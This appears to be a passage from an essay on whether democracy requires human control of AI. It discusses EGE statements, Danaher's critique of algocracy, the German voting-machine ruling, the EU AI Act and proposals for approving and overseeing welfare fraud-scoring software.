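The EGE's 2018 statement gives the clearest support for the claim that AI must not damage democracy. Its entry on democracy rejects technologies that threaten the diversity of values by both influencing political decisions and infringing free expression or access to information. Influence alone does not meet this description, since every newspaper influences political decisions. The EGE was worried about the secret profiling of voters and messages tailored to manipulate them. Human control does little to prevent this, because a campaign manager can choose every target group, approve every message and still manipulate voters.

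The EGE also wrote that key decisions about AI "should" result from debate, which is close to, but weaker than, the claim that AI rules are legitimate only if people make them democratically. Its first reason was that public dialogue makes decisions more inclusive, informed and farsighted. That reason would no longer apply if a committee of experts did better. Its second reason was that dignity and autonomy involve a right to self-determination "through the means of democracy". On that view, people are entitled to help set the rules even when experts would write better ones.

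However, it is not enough for a decision about AI to be made democratically. The EGE wanted democratic deliberation to determine which good AI should serve, and inferred that AI systems should respect fundamental rights. This inference fails when a majority wants something that violates those rights, and the Dutch parliament's tough line on benefit fraud shows how easily that happens.

The EGE held that people ought to determine which values technology serves, that machines must not decide this, and that people exercise their self-determination through democracy. A reader can infer from these claims that democracy requires humans to stay in control, although the EGE never wrote this. If software chose the goals of public policy, people would no longer govern themselves. This is a good argument, but it only supports human control over the choice of goals. It gives no reason for a caseworker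 to read each file once parliament has set the goals and the software applies them faithfully.

Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, support the same claim with a different argument. They start from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that democracy means voters choose leaders in competitive elections and then let them govern. Software that designed whatever policies a majority supports would leave out leadership and strategic decisions. Suppose such software finds that 55 per cent of voters want lower housing benefits and drafts the cut. Nobody has argued for the cut in public or offered the losers a compromise, and voters have nobody to vote out if it goes badly. This too is an argument for keeping human politicians, and it gives little reason to keep human caseworkers.

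### Human control without democracy

An autocrat could use software to rank citizens by how likely they are to join a protest. He could understand the model, read every file himself, override the ranking when he disagrees and switch the software off. He would then have all the abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act requires of an overseer, and he would plainly be responsible for every arrest, but the citizens would have no say in the ranking or the arrests.

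Democratic control is also possible when no official reviews individual decisions. A parliament can debate for a year and then vote in public to pay child benefit automatically to every registered parent. No official checks the payments, but voters know the rule and can elect people who will change it.

In many countries, human control of AI would mean control by unaccountable rulers. The EGE's *Defending democracy in Europe* (2024) cites research showing that 71 per cent of the world's population lives in autocracies, up from 48 per cent a decade earlier. It also warns that authoritarian populists often "bend" the law instead of breaking it, by following its letter while violating its spirit. A government could easily bend a duty of human oversight in this way by appointing loyal overseers, training them well and documenting each override, while using the system against its opponents.

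Companies can have the same kind of control. OpenAI's managers decided on their own when to pause training in 2026 and when to resume. The EGE's *Democracy in the Digital Age* (2023) describes another case, from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near an infected person. Almost every phone ran on software from Google or Apple, so the apps had to work with both. The two companies built a common interface that stored the data on people's phones, as leading privacy experts had recommended. Many countries adopted it, and some redesigned apps they were already developing.

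The result was good for privacy, and humans were in control throughout, but two companies had settled a question of public health policy. The EGE used an idea from the philosopher Michael Walzer to explain the problem. Walzer divides society into spheres such as the market, politics, education and health care. He accepts some inequality within each sphere, but objects when an advantage in one gives someone power in another. Earning a place in the phone market by making good phones does not entitle a company to a say in how a country fights an epidemic.

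Dependence can also make delegation hard to reverse. Google's AI company DeepMind used patient data from British hospitals to develop an app that identifies patients at risk of acute kidney disease. The hospitals could use it free for five years, after which DeepMind could set a price. A hospital whose staff had come to rely on the app could still have refused to pay, but giving it up would have been hard. The EGE therefore suggested conditions for such partnerships, such as a human rights impact assessment before anyone signs and open-source software, which would at least let another supplier take over.

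These two texts changed the EGE's position considerably. In 2018 it mostly contrasted humans with machines. By 2023, under a new chair but with van den Hoven still a member, it was more concerned with which humans have power. It now defended a "thick" conception of democracy, which adds fundamental rights, minority protection, solidarity and the participation of citizens in social and economic life to the fair elections and working institutions that a thin conception requires. Large language models such as ChatGPT had recently become popular, and the EGE called for society to deliberate on whether such arrangements are desirable at all.

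This is an improvement on 2018, because it explains what is wrong with the autocrat who reads every file. But the EGE also came to include public housing, health care and protection from market forces in what democracy needs. Voters disagree about how much of this the state should provide, and a democracy has to allow that disagreement. If every departure from the EGE's social policy counts as a threat to democracy, we can no longer use the term to identify the departures that stop people from governing themselves.

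### Danaher's case against algocracy

According to *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (2022), John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) makes one of the best-known philosophical arguments on this subject. Algocracy is government through algorithms that structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. A tax office that lets software choose whom to audit is already partly algocratic, even if officials carry out the audits.

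Danaher asks whether such a system is legitimate, meaning whether it can rightfully exercise authority over people. He judges legitimacy by both the results and the fairness of the procedure, whereas some philosophers consider only results and others only procedure. If only results mattered, cruelty to witnesses could be acceptable whenever it led to more accurate verdicts. A respectful process that reliably produced terrible decisions would be beyond criticism if only procedure mattered.

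He models his argument on David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know more. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people know better than others how to achieve them, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund rejects this conclusion because a procedure must be justifiable to citizens in terms they can understand. Danaher applies the same requirement to software:

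1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimacy.

Amazon's warehouses illustrate the second step. Workers once shelved books with books and furniture with furniture. Under "chaotic storage", software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so a kettle may lie next to a novel. Everyone understands that this saves space and time, but no worker can find the kettle without the software. Danaher fears that public authorities will adopt systems that are easy to follow at first and then grow beyond anyone's understanding.

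Danaher considers several objections. One is that citizens need only know that a system picks out likely tax evaders. He replies that respect for people as moral equals requires that they be able to scrutinise the factors the system uses, though not every technical detail. Another is that engineers could build systems that people can understand. He accepts this in principle but sees three obstacles. Law protects many algorithms as trade secrets or government secrets, machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, and any new program works together with many others, written by different teams. He adds that even if the programmers do understand the system, citizens are no better off, because an expert elite then rules them.

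Legal secrecy is the weakest of these obstacles, since parliaments and courts can remove it, as Italian judges did for the algorithm that assigned teachers. The argument is also vague about how much comprehension legitimacy requires. Few citizens could explain their country's tax code, but that does not make their tax bills illegitimate. A tax bill is acceptable because the taxpayer can hire somebody who understands the code, and a judge can test every step. An uninterpretable algorithm would not meet that standard, but one that independent experts can examine and explain might.

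A stronger reply is that opacity does no harm by itself. Software that times a city's traffic lights constrains every driver, and hardly anyone understands it, but it violates nobody's rights. Opacity matters when it leads to a further harm, such as leaving a benefits claimant unable to learn why her payment stopped. This reply is persuasive for traffic lights but makes little difference to benefits, because the welfare office owes the claimant reasons and breaches that duty if nobody can supply them.

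Danaher doubts that people should simply resist algocracy, because tax offices, for example, are short of staff and software can find patterns of evasion that officials miss. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from the prejudices of officials, and that privileged people may prefer human discretion because it favours them. He does not endorse this argument, because programmers can build their prejudices into software. He examines four ways of keeping people involved, the simplest being human review, and doubts that any is enough on its own, though some combination might be. The figures on how often reviewers miss errors support his doubts about review.

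### What people accept as legitimate

Experiments can measure whether people think a decision is legitimate, but they can't settle Danaher's question of whether it is. For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 participants. Each read about one of three arrangements: EU politicians deciding alone, an AI system deciding alone, or the two deciding together. They then rated how open the arrangement was to citizens, how good the process was and how good they expected the results to be.

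The participants considered politicians acting alone the most open to citizens. They saw no difference in the process or the results between politicians alone and politicians working with AI. They tended to regard an AI system that decided alone as illegitimate. Adding politicians therefore removed most of their objection to the AI system, although the participants could not know how much the politicians would contribute.

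In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin (2022) asked participants to rate short descriptions of public decisions, varying the importance of the decision, the data, the errors and the safeguards. Participants saw algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when a human was in the loop, especially in important matters such as parole, policing and health care. This held even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors.

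This finding gives a welfare office an incentive to add human oversight in name only. A caseworker who approves every flag costs little and changes nothing, but her presence may make the public more willing to accept the fraud score. Participants in such experiments read that a human is involved and reasonably assume that she influences the decision. Real claimants know hardly more. Wilson and colleagues' term "humanwashing" fits an office that relies on this assumption.

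Public opinion matters because people who regard a system as illegitimate may stop cooperating with it. But a survey cannot replace evidence that the overseer corrects mistakes. Surveys would be more informative if researchers told participants how many errors the overseer catches and then asked them again.

### When a democracy chooses to delegate

Danaher's argument seems to leave out the possibility that citizens want an algorithm to decide. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) discusses an example from Albania, where the government announced that an AI avatar would select the winners of all its supplier contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to eliminate corruption and bias. In the New York Times, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Andrew Sorota worried that people whose democratic institutions are failing may be too quick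 to welcome such a system. They predicted that without transparency and a way to challenge its decisions, citizens will feel wronged and have no recourse.

The case for letting the Albanians try is stronger than it may look. A corrupt official who sells road contracts is not accountable to the public either, and an elected government can decide that software would do less harm. Democracies also delegate decisions to people whom voters cannot dismiss and whose reasoning most voters cannot follow, such as the independent central bankers who set interest rates in many countries.

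The EGE would probably not accept the comparison as a defence. In 2024 it gave interest rates as an example of a matter that has escaped democratic control. It argued that important economic questions should return to democratic control, because people stop taking part when their vote has no effect on things that matter. Central banks have a good answer, since politicians facing an election are tempted to set rates too low. But that answer shows that each delegation needs its own justification, and that winning an election does not justify every delegation.

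Delegation can also hide a political choice. Someone has to decide how the Albanian software weighs price against quality and whether it favours local firms. A corrupt minister who can no longer pick the winner may still be able to write the criteria so that his cousin's company wins, even if the software applies them consistently to every bidder.

A democracy may therefore choose to delegate decisions to machines, within limits that come from democracy itself. Today's voters cannot take that choice away from future voters, so the delegation must be reversible in practice, and the state has to keep staff who could do the work. A majority also cannot remove the rights of a minority. Even if most voters support using the software, a losing bidder or a rejected claimant keeps the right to be given reasons for the decision and to challenge it in court.

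### The German voting machine judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has set a much stricter standard for how understandable voting must be. In the parliamentary election of 2005, about two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed a button, and the machine stored the vote and later displayed the totals. Two voters complained, and on 3 March 2009 the court held that using these machines had been unconstitutional.

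The court held that the constitution's principles of democracy, the republic and the rule of law require elections to be public. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the vote and the count reliably and without special expert knowledge. Anyone who can count can watch officials count paper ballots, but with the Nedap machines, voters and election officials could only read the result on a display and trust it. Official testing, security measures and published technical details could not make up for this, because ordinary citizens would still depend on experts. The court reached this conclusion without finding that the machines had miscounted.

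The election remained valid because there was no evidence of errors that would have changed the result. The court accepted that a machine may count votes if citizens can check the count, for instance because the machine also produces a paper record that each voter sees before it drops into a box. The constitution protects the ability to verify the count, whether people or machines do the counting.

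The full standard would be difficult to extend to a fraud score. A secret ballot cannot be traced to the voter, so nobody can later prove that the machine recorded her vote wrongly, but a claimant knows her own bank accounts, receives a decision with her name on it and can ask a court to appoint an expert. An election also determines who holds power, and the people who run it may have an interest in the result. If every algorithm had to be as easy to check as a pile of ballot papers, authorities could not use even moderately complex statistical models, including some that produce better results for claimants than officials do.

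The court's reasoning extends best to procedures that share these features, such as sortition, the random selection of citizens for public office or an assembly. The EGE discussed sortition in 2024 as a way to make decisions more representative, and noted that people might manipulate it. If a government's software draws the 150 members of an assembly, nobody can tell from the list of names whether the draw was fair. Drawing numbered balls in public would solve this problem, and so would software that bases the draw on dice thrown in public, so that any citizen could repeat it.

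A weaker form of the principle applies more widely. When an authority has an interest in the result, its assurance that experts have tested the software is not enough. The Dutch government asked for trust in SyRI on that basis. For most administrative software, it should be enough to give access to independent experts, courts and the affected person's own adviser.

### How the EU exercises collective control

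The AI Act lets elected bodies decide some questions of delegation in advance for everyone. The table shows who makes the main choices.

| Choice | Who decides | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit a practice (Article 5) | Parliament and Council | New legislation |
| Let police use live facial recognition within the Act's exceptions | Each member state | National legislation, which may be stricter |
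| Add a use to the high-risk list in an area it already covers (Article 7) | The Commission | Parliament or Council can object before the change takes effect |
| Add a whole new area to the list | Parliament and Council | New legislation |

The prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, are the strongest form of collective control because no amount of human oversight makes a prohibited practice lawful. They cover certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work, among other practices. Suppose the welfare office lowered people's standing because neighbours had complained about their loud music, and then cut their benefits. That would probably be prohibited social scoring, even if a caseworker reviewed every file carefully, because the penalty is unrelated to the behaviour.

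Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, police may use it only if their country's law allows it. If a national parliament does nothing, police therefore cannot use the technology. This is a sensible default for a practice that is hard to reverse once the cameras are in place.

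The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if its risks are at least as great as those of uses already listed. It must consider, among other factors, whether a person can override the system. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, including those who are absent, so a busy Parliament will usually let the Commission's choice stand.

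This procedure makes sense because a new law can take years and companies may start using a harmful system within weeks, but it still moves decisions away from elected politicians. The EGE warned in 2023 that when lawmakers know too little about a technology, administrators fill the gaps in the law and may depart from what lawmakers intended. It added that the administrators may know less than the companies. The technical standard on human oversight, which is still unfinished, extends the problem because private bodies write such standards.

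The list also covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Software that only helps a party with logistics, such as planning where volunteers knock on doors, is exempt if voters are not directly exposed to its output. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a system that sends persuasive messages to voters will need human oversight. But the deployer, which may be the party that wants to win, assigns the overseer. The overseer can prevent the system from inventing quotations, if she chooses to, but she has little reason to stop it from being too persuasive. Voters therefore need people outside the campaign, such as election authorities, journalists and rival parties, to protect them.

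In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature that September, and the EU was among the first to sign. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by Council of Europe members, and binds only those that ratify it.

Two of its articles correspond closely to what the EGE asked for. Article 5 requires measures to stop people from using AI to undermine democratic institutions, and to protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely. Article 19 requires states to "seek to ensure" public discussion of important questions about AI "as appropriate", which is cautious wording, and a government could claim to have complied after a short online consultation. States must also assess whether some uses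 require a moratorium or a ban. National security activities, which involve some of the systems that citizens know least about, are exempt.

### Public approval before use

All of these rules apply to types of system. A town that wants to buy a particular fraud score needs a decision about that score. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight. He concluded that people cannot perform the tasks these policies give them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed two steps before an agency may use an algorithm:

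1. The agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with evidence that the planned human oversight works.
2. The public must be able to review this justification, and the agency may go ahead only after democratic approval.

Green's proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. At present the welfare office may assume that its caseworkers will catch errors, and families have to find out when they don't. Under the proposal, the office would have to test the caseworkers first, for example on several hundred old claims whose correct outcome is known. This would show whether a caseworker's review adds more errors than it corrects. If it does, the office could redesign the caseworker's task or abandon the software before anyone lost their rent money.

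The main objections to such a test are cost and delay. A small town has neither the researchers nor the staff time to run one. Delay can also hurt people. If caseworkers wrongly stop 50 payments in every thousand and the software would wrongly stop 20, an office that decides 1,000 claims a month makes 180 avoidable mistakes during a six-month review. But nobody can know the figure of 20 without the kind of test Green wants. Towns that buy the same software could share one trial, though each would still have to check that its own caseworkers have similar time and training. For software that only sorts the post, a short written justification would be enough.

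Public approval also has problems. Few people will read a 60-page report on a fraud score, and the meeting may attract only the supplier and a few angry taxpayers. A panel of randomly chosen citizens would be more representative, but the EGE reports the usual doubts that members may lack expertise and that nobody elected them. A panel could therefore advise the town council, which would vote and be accountable for the decision. People will have little reason to take part if the review can never end in a refusal.

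Johann Laux makes a related proposal in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. Democracies limit terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions rather than simply trusting powerful people. The resulting institutions can be more trustworthy than any of the people in them. Laux wants to treat overseers of AI the same way and names six principles. The examples here apply them to the welfare office.

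| Principle | Possible rule for the welfare office |
|---|---|
| Justification | An overseer gives reasons for stopping a payment, including when she agrees with the software |
| Periodical mandates | Overseers serve for two years, and permission to use the score expires unless the council renews it |
| Collective decisions | Two people must agree before a family loses its whole benefit |
| Limited competence | Overseers can correct decisions but cannot change the threshold |
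| Justiciability and accountability | A court can review each decision, and the head of the office answers to the council |
| Transparency | The office publishes how often overseers disagree with the software and how often appeals succeed |

Green asks for proof before the software goes into use, while most of Laux's principles apply afterwards. An office needs both, because a successful trial in March is weak evidence of how tired caseworkers will perform in November. The expiry date may be the most useful rule in the table. Authorities rarely abandon software on their own initiative, since that means admitting a mistake. If permission lapses every two years, somebody has to justify the score in public again, using two years of figures.

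The disadvantages are again practical. Two overseers cost twice as much as one, and staff leave just as they have learned where the software fails. Distrust can also discourage good people, who may not want a job where they must defend every decision. An office should therefore reserve the strictest rules for decisions that can lead to someone losing her home.

The EGE's later advice suggests a simpler addition. In 2024 it recommended that policy makers recognise how much democratic decision-making can happen in the ordinary preparation, running and evaluation of policies, and that officials work openly with citizens' associations. For the fraud score, the most important ordinary decision is where to set the threshold, which the supplier's update changed without any debate. An association of claimants could attend the meeting where the office sets the threshold, and the council could vote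 on it along with the budget.
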